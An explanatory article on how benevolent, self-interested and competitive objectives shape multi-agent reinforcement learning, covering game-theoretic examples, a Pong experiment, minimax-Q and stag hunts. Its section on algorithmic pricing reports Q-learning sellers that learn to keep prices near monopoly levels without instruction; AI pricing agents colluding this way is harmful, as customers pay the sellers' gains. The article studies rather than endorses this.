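# Benevolence and competitiveness among learning agents with different objectives

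## What makes a learning agent benevolent, self-interested or competitive

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the rewards or results it receives. When several agents share an environment, each one's actions affect the others' results, so it matters how each agent's objective takes the others into account. Researchers in artificial intelligence and game theory study this by giving agents different objectives, letting them learn side by side, and measuring how the whole group fares. Their settings range from video games and simulated traffic to markets in which software sets prices.

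*Multiagent Systems* (Stone and Veloso, 2000), a survey of the field from a machine learning perspective, distinguishes three attitudes among agents with different goals. Benevolent agents are willing to help each other reach their goals. Selfish agents consider only their own goals when they act. Competitive agents are in a zero-sum situation, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so each must oppose the other's goals to reach its own. Stone and Veloso classified systems by how much the agents differ and how much they communicate, and wrote that if they had added a third dimension, it would have been benevolence versus competitiveness.

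An agent can be benevolent toward some agents and competitive toward others. In robotic soccer, which the survey recommends as a test bed, every player has teammates with the same goal and opponents with the opposite one. Benevolence and competitiveness therefore describe how two agents relate more than they describe either agent alone.

### The benevolent agent assumption

For some years the field hardly needed the distinction, because its work, then called distributed artificial intelligence, dealt with programs that divided up a common task. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) complained that virtually everyone in the field assumed that agents had identical or non-conflicting goals, and named this the "benevolent agent assumption". In his account of the early research at Hebrew University, Rosenschein credits the group with coining the term "benevolent agents"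 for those earlier systems.

Rosenschein and Genesereth objected that the assumption removed most of what there was to study. Autonomous vehicles from two allied armies might meet while on different missions and need to cooperate only partly. Even enemies might both prefer to avoid combat for a while. An automated secretary arranging a meeting has to represent its owner's wishes against those of another secretary. They thought that even robots building a space station with a single shared goal would have small conflicts, such as when one runs low on fuel, that they could settle by negotiation.

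To handle such cases, the two authors borrowed the payoff matrix from game theory, a table that lists what each player receives for every combination of moves. They also let the agents make binding promises, which doesn't require any agent to be benevolent. Each agent announces the joint outcomes it would accept, and if some outcome is on every agent's list, all of them must carry out their part of it.

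Once benevolence became an optional assumption, researchers had to define it, and they disagreed. Mohamed and Huhns sort the definitions into two groups in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*. Rosenschein and Genesereth called agents benevolent if they had common or at least compatible goals, while Jennings, Wooldridge, d'Inverno, Luck and others required a benevolent agent to accept every request for help.

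Both definitions drew objections. Durfee and colleagues replied in 1987 that agents with shared goals are really selfish, since they act only to advance their own interpretation of those goals. Castelfranchi objected that an agent that always does as asked is neither autonomous nor rational. Mohamed and Huhns tried to avoid both criticisms by defining a benevolent agent as one that helps voluntarily, expects no immediate reward, and does not give up its own goal to help. In their simulated example, a driver who finds a mattress in the road takes 5 clock cycles to steer round it or 10 to remove it. Removing it spares the drivers behind, but a driver who is running late leaves it there.

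The definition based on compatible goals describes the agents' situation, the one based on accepting requests describes their behaviour, and neither allows for degrees. A proposal by Jennings and Hogg (1997), which Mohamed and Huhns also describe, is closer to what experimenters now do. In it, an agent computes an expected individual utility and an expected social utility, and its character depends on how much weight it gives each.

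### Reward, policy and equilibrium

Most of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning. After each action the agent receives a number, its reward. A policy is the rule by which it picks actions, usually a set of probabilities for each situation it may face. Learning consists of adjusting the policy so as to raise the expected sum of rewards,

J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ],

where π is the policy, Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

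A single agent learning in a fixed environment searches for the best policy. With several agents, each one's reward also depends on what the others do. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives the usual description of the agents' problems as interdependent, with equilibria instead of a single optimum. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, and one of them may be worse for every agent than another.

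Learning is also harder when other agents are learning too. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning, explains the "moving target problem". As agent A updates its policy, the best response for agent B changes, so an action that was right for B may later be wrong in the same observed state. The problem gets worse the less the agents know about each other's policies. A learner that is guaranteed to find the best policy when alone has no such guarantee among other learners. Stone and Veloso mention an experiment by Sandholm and Crites (1996) on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, described below. A learning agent performed optimally against a fixed opponent, but no stable solution appeared when both agents were learning.

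Stone and Veloso warn that competition can lead to an "arms race", in which opponents adapt to each other in ever more specialised ways and never settle on good play. They also point to credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent's action caused a reward. If an agent starts to win more often, the score alone does not show whether it has improved or its opponent has got worse.

Agents with exactly the same interests can still fail to coordinate on the best outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses a cooperative game with one equilibrium worth 4 and another worth 3. Agents that learn independently and occasionally try random actions settle on the one worth 3, because they lose less there when a partner makes a mistake, and a partner who is still exploring makes mistakes regularly. More data or a larger network would not help.

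### The objective as a weighted sum

Experimenters usually build an attitude into an agent by changing what it maximises. In the simplest version, for two agents, agent 1's objective is

U₁ = r₁ + w·r₂,

where r₁ is its own reward, r₂ is the other agent's reward, and w is a weight that the experimenter sets. If w is positive, the agent is benevolent. If w is zero, it is self-interested. If w is negative, it is competitive, and will give up some of its own reward to reduce the other's.

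The size of the weight matters as well as its sign. At w = 1 the agent maximises the total of both rewards, and at w = −1 it maximises its own reward minus the other agent's. As w grows very large, the agent approaches pure altruism, where it ignores its own reward. In bigger groups, r₂ is either the sum or the average of the other agents' rewards. With ten other agents, a weight of 1 on their sum makes each of them as important as the agent itself, while a weight of 1 on their average makes each a tenth as important.

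Other formulas exist. For example, in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for coming close to a preferred ratio between its own and others' reward, which they call its social value orientation. The weighted sum is easier to calculate with, and most of the general points follow from it.

### A prisoner's dilemma for three kinds of player

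The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game in which selfish play leaves both sides worse off. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator 0.

McKee and colleagues borrow two terms from social psychology. The "given matrix" lists the payoffs set by the rules. The "effective matrix" lists how much a particular player values the same outcomes, and the player acts on those values. The table below gives both matrices for the first player, with the weighted sum worked out for three values of w.

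| First player / second player | Given payoffs (first, second) | Self-interested, w = 0 | Values both equally, w = 1 | Maximises the difference, w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates / cooperates | 3, 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Defects / cooperates | 4, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperates / defects | 0, 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Defects / defects | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An action is dominant if it is better whatever the other player does. For the self-interested player, defecting is dominant because it yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. For the player who values both payoffs equally, cooperating is dominant because it yields 6 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 4 instead of 2 against a defector. For the player who maximises the difference, defecting is dominant because it yields 4 instead of 0 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −4 against a defector.

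Two self-interested players get 1 each, two players at w = 1 get 3 each, and in a mixed pair the benevolent player gets 0 and the selfish one gets 4. Cooperation becomes the dominant action once w exceeds 1/3, so an agent can cooperate without valuing the other as highly as itself. The mixed pair's total of 4 is higher than the 2 that two selfish players get, but all of it goes to the selfish player.

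In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, self-interested and competitive players both defect, but for different reasons, so an observer could not tell them apart. Stone and Veloso describe the players in the dilemma as selfish but "not inherently competitive", because neither is out to thwart the other and both may cooperate in some circumstances, such as repeated play. The two kinds of player would choose differently if offered either 3 for each player or 2 for themselves and 0 for the other. A self-interested agent would take the first option, and one that maximises the difference between its own payoff and the other player's would take the second.

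### Common interest and conflict in the same game

The prisoner's dilemma mixes a reason to cooperate with a reason not to, and for two players there is an exact way to separate them. Define

c = (r₁ + r₂)/2 and d = (r₁ − r₂)/2.

Then r₁ = c + d and r₂ = c − d, for every outcome of any two-player game. The c part is a team game, in which both players receive the same amount. The d part is a zero-sum game, in which one player loses whatever the other receives. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use this split to define a fair value for a game. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) includes the same split and a short argument that it is unique. The argument is that a game that is both a team game and a zero-sum game must give both players zero in every outcome, so nothing can be moved from one part to the other.

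Kalai and Kalai give an example with two hot-dog vendors. Each must take a cart to either the airport, which has 80 customers, or the beach, which has 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

| Vendor 1 / vendor 2 | Profits ($) | Common part, c | Conflict part, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport / airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40 |
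| Airport / beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20 |
| Beach / airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260 |
| Beach / beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100 |

Two self-interested vendors both go to the beach, the dominant choice for each, and make $400 between them. The best total is $680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport. Benevolence helps here, but less reliably than in the prisoner's dilemma. If both vendors maximise the total, they consider only the common part of the game, which has two equilibria. One is the $680 arrangement. In the other, vendor 1 goes to the airport and vendor 2 to the beach, they make $440, and neither can raise the total by moving alone.

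Kalai and Kalai's own solution doesn't require benevolence. The vendors sign a binding agreement to earn the $680 together, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 enough to leave them with $440 and $240 respectively. This requires contracts and side payments, which usually aren't available to agents in a simulated game.

Putting c and d into the agent's objective shows what the weight w does:

U₁ = (1 + w)·c + (1 − w)·d.

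Raising w gives the common part of the game more weight in the agent's objective and the conflict part less. The agent ignores the conflict part at w = 1 and the common part at w = −1. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating adds 1 to c and subtracts 2 from d whatever the other player does, so the player's choice depends only on w.

The formula implies that an agent's attitude can affect its choices only when the game contains both parts, c and d. In a purely zero-sum game c is zero throughout, so every agent with w below 1 ranks the outcomes in the same order, and a mildly benevolent agent plays exactly as a spiteful one does. In a pure team game d is zero, so every agent with w above −1 ranks the outcomes in the same order. McKee and colleagues, following the economist Thomas Schelling, call games with both parts mixed-motive and the others pure-motive. If an experimenter gives agents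 new attitudes and sees no change in their behavior, the reason may be that the game is pure-motive.

The split also bears on the moving-target problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes learners that each adjust their policy in the direction that raises their own reward. A single learner climbs a fixed slope. Several learners may have no common slope, and their combined movement can include a rotation that makes them circle an equilibrium instead of approaching it. In a two-player game, this rotation can come only from the conflict part, because agents with identical rewards climb the same slope. If both agents raise their weights towards 1, their learning should therefore become steadier as well as more cooperative. This applies to idealised learners taking small steps, which could still climb to the lower of two peaks.

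### The game and the agent

An agent can be called competitive either because the rules set the agents against each other or because it puts a negative weight on another agent's reward. In both cases, the agent gains when others lose, but an experimenter controls the rules and the weight separately.

Grefenstette and Daley (1996), as summarised by Stone and Veloso, studied two robots that move around a space in which a morsel of food appears at random. In one version, both robots must be at the food to capture it. In the other, each tries to get there first. The robots and the space are the same in both versions, so the conflict comes from the rule for who succeeds. Experiments with the weight w instead keep the given matrix and change how an agent values its entries.

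In practice the distinction can blur, since rewarding a robot for its partner's success changes its reward however one describes it. The experimenter can keep the two apart by continuing to record the original payoffs. A change in the agent's objective then counts as a change of attitude, and one can ask whether it led to a better result by the original standard. Without that record the comparison would be meaningless, because agents scored by their own objectives would seem to do better merely for having been given a larger weight. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player with w = 1 values mutual cooperation at 6 and a selfish player values it at 3, though each receives 3.

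### Measuring the joint outcome

The usual measure of how a group fares is the sum of its members' original rewards, which reinforcement learning researchers call the collective return. It is simple and matches what agents at w = 1 would maximise in a two-player game, but it does not reflect how the rewards are distributed among the members.

Suppose that five agents receive a reward of 10 each, and that in another group four agents receive 2 each and the fifth receives 52. The second group has the higher total, 60 against 50, but its median, the reward of the middle-ranked agent, is 2 instead of 10. McKee and colleagues report the median for this reason, along with an equality score based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The score is 1 when all agents receive the same positive reward and 0 when a single agent receives everything. On the usual formula, the first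 group scores 1 and the second about 0.33.

McKee and colleagues found groups like the second one in an apple-gathering game. Of all the populations they trained, those made up entirely of altruists had the highest total and the lowest equality score, 0.29. Most of the agents worked for others' benefit, while a few collected the apples. Whether such a population has done well depends on whether one values the total or equality more, and readers can't weigh the two if a study reports only the total.

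### Who belongs to the group

All of these measures cover only the agents that the experimenter counts, which can matter a lot when the agents are pricing software. Two sellers of similar products are in a social dilemma because each is tempted to undercut the other, though both earn more if both keep their prices high. Most discussions of social dilemmas treat cooperation as the good outcome, but competition law exists to prevent this kind, which harms customers that a measure covering only the sellers would leave out.

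*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two such sellers. Each was a Q-learning program, a simple learner that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. There were 15 possible prices, and a situation consisted of the two prices from the previous period, so each table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each program was rewarded only for its own profit (w = 0), began by choosing prices at random, and experimented less over time. The programs had no channel for communicating, no instruction to collude, and no prior knowledge of the market.

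To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues placed the average profit on a scale,

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

where 0 means ordinary competition and 1 means that the sellers do as well as a monopolist would. Across a wide range of learning settings Δ came out between 70 and 90 percent, and it was about 85 percent in the experiment they examined most closely. The programs usually needed a great many periods to settle down, about 850,000 on average at the midpoint of the settings.

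Researchers disagree about why pricing programs learn to keep prices high. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, its rival cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to their old prices. Calvano's team interprets this as a learned scheme of punishment and forgiveness, which makes undercutting unprofitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. They again found high prices, 67 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, and the same drop and return. (This price figure is not directly comparable with the 85 percent for profits.) But the programs reacted similarly when the experimenters forced one of them to *raise* its price, even though a price increase gives no reason for punishment. When programs from different pairs were put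 together with learning switched off, the figure fell from 67 to 13 percent. A single period of undercutting did not pay in 92 percent of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would expect, but the best longer deviation would have raised a program's profit by 17.5 percent on average. The programs never discovered it because they had stopped experimenting by then. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices are a habit of the particular pair and do not depend on a threat of punishment.

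Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer learning algorithm that can choose any price within a range. It could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 periods, which is still about six years at one price change an hour. Frick found that learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations. This may support the original explanation, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider one-period deviations too weak a test. Their own results apply only to Q-learning with a table, so it is unclear which explanation fits the newer algorithms. For the original experiment, the explanation based on habit seems better supported.

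Some evidence also comes from real markets. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by almost a third after two nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one did. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models, lists further studies that link pricing software to higher prices, including one of sellers on Amazon. This evidence does not establish that the petrol stations' software learned the way the simulated programs did, because firms rarely disclose how their software works.

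For the two programs, the joint outcome is excellent by every measure in the previous section, because total profit is high and, in a symmetric market, can be divided fairly evenly. They reached it without being benevolent. Making them benevolent towards each other would not help anyone else, because two sellers who each maximised the sum of their profits would aim for the monopoly price. Neither program's objective nor Δ includes the customers. If customers are added to the group, the same prices make the joint outcome worse, because customers pay for the sellers' gains and some people who would have bought at the competitive price now buy nothing.

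## Pong with an adjustable reward for scoring

The pricing programs earned their profits under one fixed set of rules. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) also used two self-interested learners, but varied the reward for scoring. The learners played Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one misses. The agent that missed always received −1, and the agent that scored received ρ, which took nine values from +1, as in ordinary Pong, down to −1.

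Each paddle had its own deep Q-network, a system that the company DeepMind had built to play Atari games. Q-learning estimates the total future reward, Q, of each action in each situation. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received and the second term is the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new situation s′. The pricing programs kept these estimates in a table. Screen images are far too numerous for that, so a neural network calculates the estimates from the picture.

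The agents could move up, move down, stand still or "fire", which launches the ball. Each agent's only information about the other came from the screen. Training lasted 12.5 million time steps, and the share of random actions fell from 100 to 5 percent during the first million steps. Each trained pair then played ten games to 21 points, with 1 percent of actions random.

### From conflict to common interest

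Under the earlier split, the common part of the game is c = (ρ − 1)/2, whoever scores. The conflict part, d, is (1 + ρ)/2 for the scorer and −(1 + ρ)/2 for the other player. The game is pure conflict at ρ = 1 and pure common interest at ρ = −1. At ρ = 0, the two parts are equal in size.

To get this effect, Tampuu and colleagues had to add a loss that both players share. Giving each agent a positive weight on the other's reward would not have worked, because ordinary Pong is zero-sum and an agent with any weight below 1 still plays to win. The original scores also sum to zero however the agents play, so they can't measure the joint outcome. The researchers instead counted how often the paddles hit the ball per point, how often it bounced off the walls between hits, and how many frames passed before someone served.

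| Reward for scoring, ρ | Conflict share of the game | Paddle-bounces per point | Wall-bounces per paddle-bounce | Serving time (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 50% | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
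| −0.5 | 25% | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 12.5% | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 0% | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rallies were shortest at ρ = 0. They were still shorter than in ordinary Pong at ρ = −0.5, where three quarters of the game is common interest, but at the next setting they were 66 times as long.

Agents produce the long rallies by moving both paddles to the top edge of the screen and sending the ball straight across. At the edge, a random action can push a paddle in only one direction, and the paddle moves back on the next step. Agents that find this technique can keep the ball in play almost indefinitely, while those that don't lose it after a few hits, so few rallies are of intermediate length. In *How friendly is your AI*, a popular account on Robohub, the same team wrote that the transition seemed to happen "without abrupt changes". That is roughly true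 of the serving times, but not of the rallies.

### Why the middle is worst

The journal version, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), discusses the best way to play at each setting. When ρ is zero or more, an agent should always try to score, even if scoring earns no reward, because scoring ends the risk of conceding. When ρ lies between 0 and −1, an endless rally is best for both agents. But an agent that is likely to miss soon does better to make its opponent miss first. At ρ = −0.5, for example, it loses 0.5 if its opponent misses and 1 if it misses itself.

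This explains why rallies are shorter at ρ = 0 than at ρ = −1, but not why they are shorter than at ρ = 1, where the agents also try to score. A plausible reason is that returning the ball is less valuable at ρ = 0. An agent that misses gets −1, while one that returns the ball to an equal opponent can expect about (ρ − 1)/2 from the rest of the point. The difference is 1 at ρ = 1 but only 0.5 at ρ = 0. As ρ falls from 1 to 0, the agents therefore have less reason to defend well but still have reason to attack. Below zero, rallies lengthen again, and the falling number of wall-bounces suggests that the agents attack less.

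Serving slows because the agent that has just scored must fire to restart the game, and a new point between equal players brings an average reward of (ρ − 1)/2, which is negative for every ρ below 1. Serving raises the server's expected reward only if its chance of winning the point exceeds 1/(1 + ρ), which is 57 percent at ρ = 0.75 and 80 percent at ρ = 0.25. At ρ = 0, even a certain win brings no reward.

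When ρ was zero or below, the agents no longer served deliberately. One percent of actions were random and one in four of those was "fire", so random actions alone would bring the ball back into play about once every 400 frames. That is close to most of the serving times in the lower half of the table. At ρ = −1, the agents' joint reward is highest if they never play, and their long rallies happened only because random actions started them. An experimenter who wanted long rallies would have to reward hits as well as punish misses.

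### How far to trust the numbers

The averages at the cooperative end don't represent a typical game, because some games contained near-endless rallies and others did not. At ρ = −1 the spread is 543 around a mean of 655, and at −0.75 the spread is larger than the mean. The same trained pair played all ten games at each setting, so the spreads measure variation between games, not between training runs. A jump this large is unlikely to be an accident, but with another pair it might have come at a somewhat different value of ρ.

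Changing ρ also changes the size of the rewards. At ρ = 0 the only reward is the −1 for missing, so the absolute values of the rewards in the payoff table add up to half their total at either end of the range. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which strategy is best, but smaller rewards can make a network learn less well. The short rallies at intermediate values of ρ could therefore be partly due to poor training.

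For the journal version, Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that their total size was the same at every setting. If that total is set to match rewards of +1 and −1, the conflict part stays at full size from ρ = 1 to 0 while the shared loss grows. From 0 to −1, the shared loss stays at full size while the conflict part shrinks. With this change, wall-bounces stayed about level as ρ fell to 0 and declined below it, without the odd peak at 0.25. Rally length still jumped near the cooperative end, so reward size does not explain the jump. Tampuu and colleagues do not comment on a dip in the middle, so the dip is less secure than the jump.

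The results may also depend on the learning algorithm. In ordinary Pong, both networks predicted future rewards of around 0.5 in most situations, although two equal players should expect about zero. Tampuu and colleagues thought that more accurate estimates might produce cooperation at higher values of ρ. *Investigation of independent reinforcement learning algorithms in multi-agent environments* (2022) compared algorithms and found that deep Q-networks were one of the two best methods in competitive Pong. In its games with a team on one side, however, independent learners failed to cooperate with their teammates.

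Both agents always had the same reward scheme, so the experiment does not show how a cooperative agent fares against a competitive one. Robohub lists this among the open questions.

### Competition as training

In ordinary Pong, rallies lengthened during training even though neither agent gains from a long rally. Each agent had to return whatever the other had learned to hit, so when one improved, the other's task became harder. This is the useful form of the arms race that Stone and Veloso warn about.

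In the journal version, Tampuu and colleagues compared a network trained against the program built into Pong with one trained against another learning network. The second network learned more slowly at first, because neither player could hit the ball, but after the full training it beat the first by an average of 21–2. Both networks then played four versions of a simple program that keeps its paddle level with the ball, each reacting at a different speed. The network trained against another learner lost to the fastest version by 1.3 points on average and beat the other three. The network trained against the built-in program lost to all four. It had learned to exploit a weakness in that program, which did not help it against other opponents.

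An arms race can also stall. Stone and Veloso describe an experiment in which Haynes and Sen (1996) evolved predators and prey together in a world whose edges wrap around. The prey began to move continuously in a straight line, and the predators never learned to catch it reliably, although a predator could have waited in its path.

Some of the benefit may come from the variety of another learner's play rather than from conflict. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots to play table tennis. In one stage, two robots rallied while aiming at targets chosen without regard to the opponent, so neither was trying to win. A robot trained this way returned more balls and placed them more accurately than one given the same amount of extra training on preset balls.

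Two robot arms at Google DeepMind first learned to sustain long cooperative rallies, according to Popular Science's *Google set up two robotic arms*, but they had more trouble with competition. When researchers told them to win points, the rallies became short, often ending in an unreturnable shot, and the arms lost some of what they had learned. They improved noticeably once they played against people, who kept the ball in play better and used a wider range of shots.

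### Measuring progress when both sides improve

Two equal players each win about half the points, whether they are beginners or experts, so their score against each other doesn't show how good they are. One remedy is to stop one player from learning while the other trains.

An early example is *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994), which used a simple form of two-player soccer on a 4 by 5 grid as its test game. A player that walks into its opponent loses the ball, so a defender who can predict the attacker's move can block it forever. The attacker therefore has to choose at random between moves, as in rock, paper, scissors. Ordinary Q-learning cannot learn to do this because it settles on one best move per situation.

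Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, stores a value for each combination of the agent's action a and the opponent's action o. It then values a situation s as

V(s) = max over π of [ min over o of Σₐ π(a)·Q(s, a, o) ],

where π(a) is the probability of choosing a. In other words, the agent picks the mixture of actions that gives the best result against the most damaging reply.

Littman trained both algorithms for a million steps, either against random moves or against a second learner of the same kind. The resulting strategies were then frozen and each tested against three opponents. The first moved at random, and every strategy won more than 99 percent of its games against it. The second was a hand-written program, and the third was a challenger trained specifically to beat the frozen strategy.

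| Algorithm and training opponent | Games won against the hand-written program | Games won against the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random moves | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, second learner | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random moves | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, second learner | 76.3% | 0% |

The strategy that did best against the hand-written program came from two Q-learners training together. By luck, it included a perfect defence against that program. The same strategy never won against its challenger. The minimax-Q strategies should have broken even with their challengers but did not, which suggests that they needed more training.

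In the later *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman discusses the objection that freezing an agent is artificial. An agent that keeps learning might not need random moves, because it could change its habits whenever an opponent began to exploit them. Littman still thinks it reasonable to want a strategy that works after learning stops. Littman's method applies only to zero-sum games, which in the Pong experiment means ρ = 1. For games that mix conflict and common interest, Littman doubts there is a general solution.

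Sony's table tennis robot Ace is a current example of testing against outsiders. It could not beat professional players in April 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace won matches against seven ranked professionals under official rules between February and April 2026.

Dong and colleagues also tested the choice of target separately from the control of the robot's body. After the practice rallies they froze the controller that moves the body and trained only the choice of where to send the ball, in matches against an older copy that they updated at intervals. As in ordinary Pong, a point was worth +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, with small bonuses for legal and accurate returns. The learned strategy won 89 percent of points against a player that always aimed at the centre, 82 percent against one that aimed at random, and 73 percent against one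 that aimed as far from its opponent as possible. All of them used the same frozen controller, so the differences come from the choice of target. On a real robot the system won three games against one recreational player, 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. The three simulated opponents followed fixed rules, however, and a challenger like Littman's might learn to predict the learned strategy, because it always chose its highest-rated target.

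## Stag hunts played by prosocial and selfish learners

The players in a stag hunt agree on the best outcome, unlike players in ordinary Pong, where one player's point is the other's loss. Even so, learners often fail to reach that outcome. The game comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. In a common version, two players choose at the same time between hunting the stag and foraging for mushrooms. Hunting together gives the highest reward, hunting alone gives the lowest, and foraging is safe.

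| First player / second player | Rewards (first, second) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts / hunts | 4, 4 | 8 |
| Hunts / forages | 0, 3 | 3 |
| Forages / hunts | 3, 0 | 3 |
| Forages / forages | 3, 3 | 6 |

Joint hunting and joint foraging are both equilibria, because a player who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 3 to 0 in the second. Determining which equilibrium a pair of learners will reach is known as the equilibrium selection problem. Game theorists call joint hunting "payoff-dominant" because it gives both players a higher payoff, and joint foraging "risk-dominant" because foraging is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt or forage.

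### How confident a hunter must be

Let p be the probability that a player assigns to its partner hunting. A selfish player expects a reward of 4p from hunting and 3 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is above 3/4. A player that values the sum of both rewards expects 8p + 3(1 − p) from hunting and 3p + 6(1 − p) from foraging, so it hunts if p is above 3/8.

The threshold falls because the player's choice affects the partner's reward only when the partner hunts. In that case, joining the hunt adds 1 to the player's own reward and 4 to the partner's. If the partner forages, it gets 3 either way, and the player still loses 3 by hunting alone.

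If a player puts weight w on the partner's reward, the threshold is 3/(4(1 + w)). This stays above zero however large w is, so joint foraging remains an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a weight above 1/3 made cooperation the better action whatever the other player did.

### Starting points that lead to joint hunting

Suppose each player starts with a belief p and, after every round, moves it a small fixed step towards what the partner just did. If both start above their thresholds, both hunt and grow more confident, and if both start below, both forage and grow less confident. If one hunts while the other forages, the hunter's belief falls and the forager's rises, so the result depends on who crosses their threshold first. With equal steps, the pair ends up hunting whenever the sum of their starting beliefs is greater than the sum of their thresholds.

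An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. The table gives basin sizes as shares of all possible pairs of starting beliefs. A "prosocial" learner values the sum of rewards.

| Pair | Both hunt from the start | Both forage from the start | One hunts, one forages | Basin of joint hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6.3% | 56.3% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
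| One prosocial | 15.6% | 28.1% | 56.3% | 38.3% |
| Both prosocial | 39.1% | 14.1% | 46.9% | 71.9% |

Making one player prosocial triples the basin of attraction for mutual stag hunting, although its selfish partner still needs 3/4 confidence that the other player will hunt. The prosocial player starts hunting at a lower level of confidence and gives up later, so its partner has more time to notice that it is hunting. The exact figures depend on the learning rule.

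### Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, considered a designer who controls only one of the learners and wants that learner to do well. They call a two-player game a generalised stag hunt if

h > c ≥ m > g,

where h is the reward for hunting together, c for foraging while the partner hunts, m for foraging together, and g for hunting alone. A prosocial agent maximises

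U₁ = (1 − α)·r₁ + α·r₂.

This is the earlier weighted sum on another scale, with w = α/(1 − α). An agent at α = 0.5 values both rewards equally, and a "selfless" agent at α = 1 ignores its own reward.

The agent prefers to hunt when its belief is above

p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

All three bracketed differences are positive, so p* falls as α rises, and the basin of joint hunting grows with either player's prosociality. At α = (m − g)/(c − g), p* reaches zero, and hunting is never worse for the agent under its own objective. A learning partner then learns that hunting gives it h instead of c. According to the theorem, some level of α in either agent is therefore enough to make joint hunting the only point where learning settles. The result extends to games with more than two strategies if every pair of strategies forms a stag hunt.

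If foraging yields the same reward whatever the partner does, as in the worked example, then c = m and the guarantee requires α = 1, meaning the agent values only its partner's reward. In this case, an agent that values both rewards equally gets a larger basin but no guarantee. If c is greater than m, a forager benefits from the partner's hunting, and a smaller α is enough. For instance, the required α is 1/3 when h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0.

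Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against setting α much above 0.5 in games that are only partly stag hunts. An agent with α close to 1 may learn behavior that lowers both its own reward and the total reward. With α at 0.5 or below, an agent will sacrifice its own reward only when doing so raises the total. Their experiments used only α = 0 and α = 0.5.

### Two players, then five

In the matrix experiment, agents received a reward of 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, while the reward for hunting alone varied. The agents learned by policy gradient. Selfish pairs did badly, and they did worse as the reward for hunting alone fell. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither change ensured success. In the simple belief model above, by contrast, making the second player prosocial helps about as much as making the first one prosocial.

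Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) report success rates for selfish learners with the same payoffs in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*. They trained pairs of deep Q-networks, which the Pong experiment also used, 1,024 times at each setting.

| Reward for hunting alone | Selfish threshold | Threshold at α = 0.5 | Selfish runs that reached joint hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
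| −2 | 75% | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| −6 | 87.5% | 43.8% | 8.6% |
| −10 | 91.7% | 45.8% | 0.0% |

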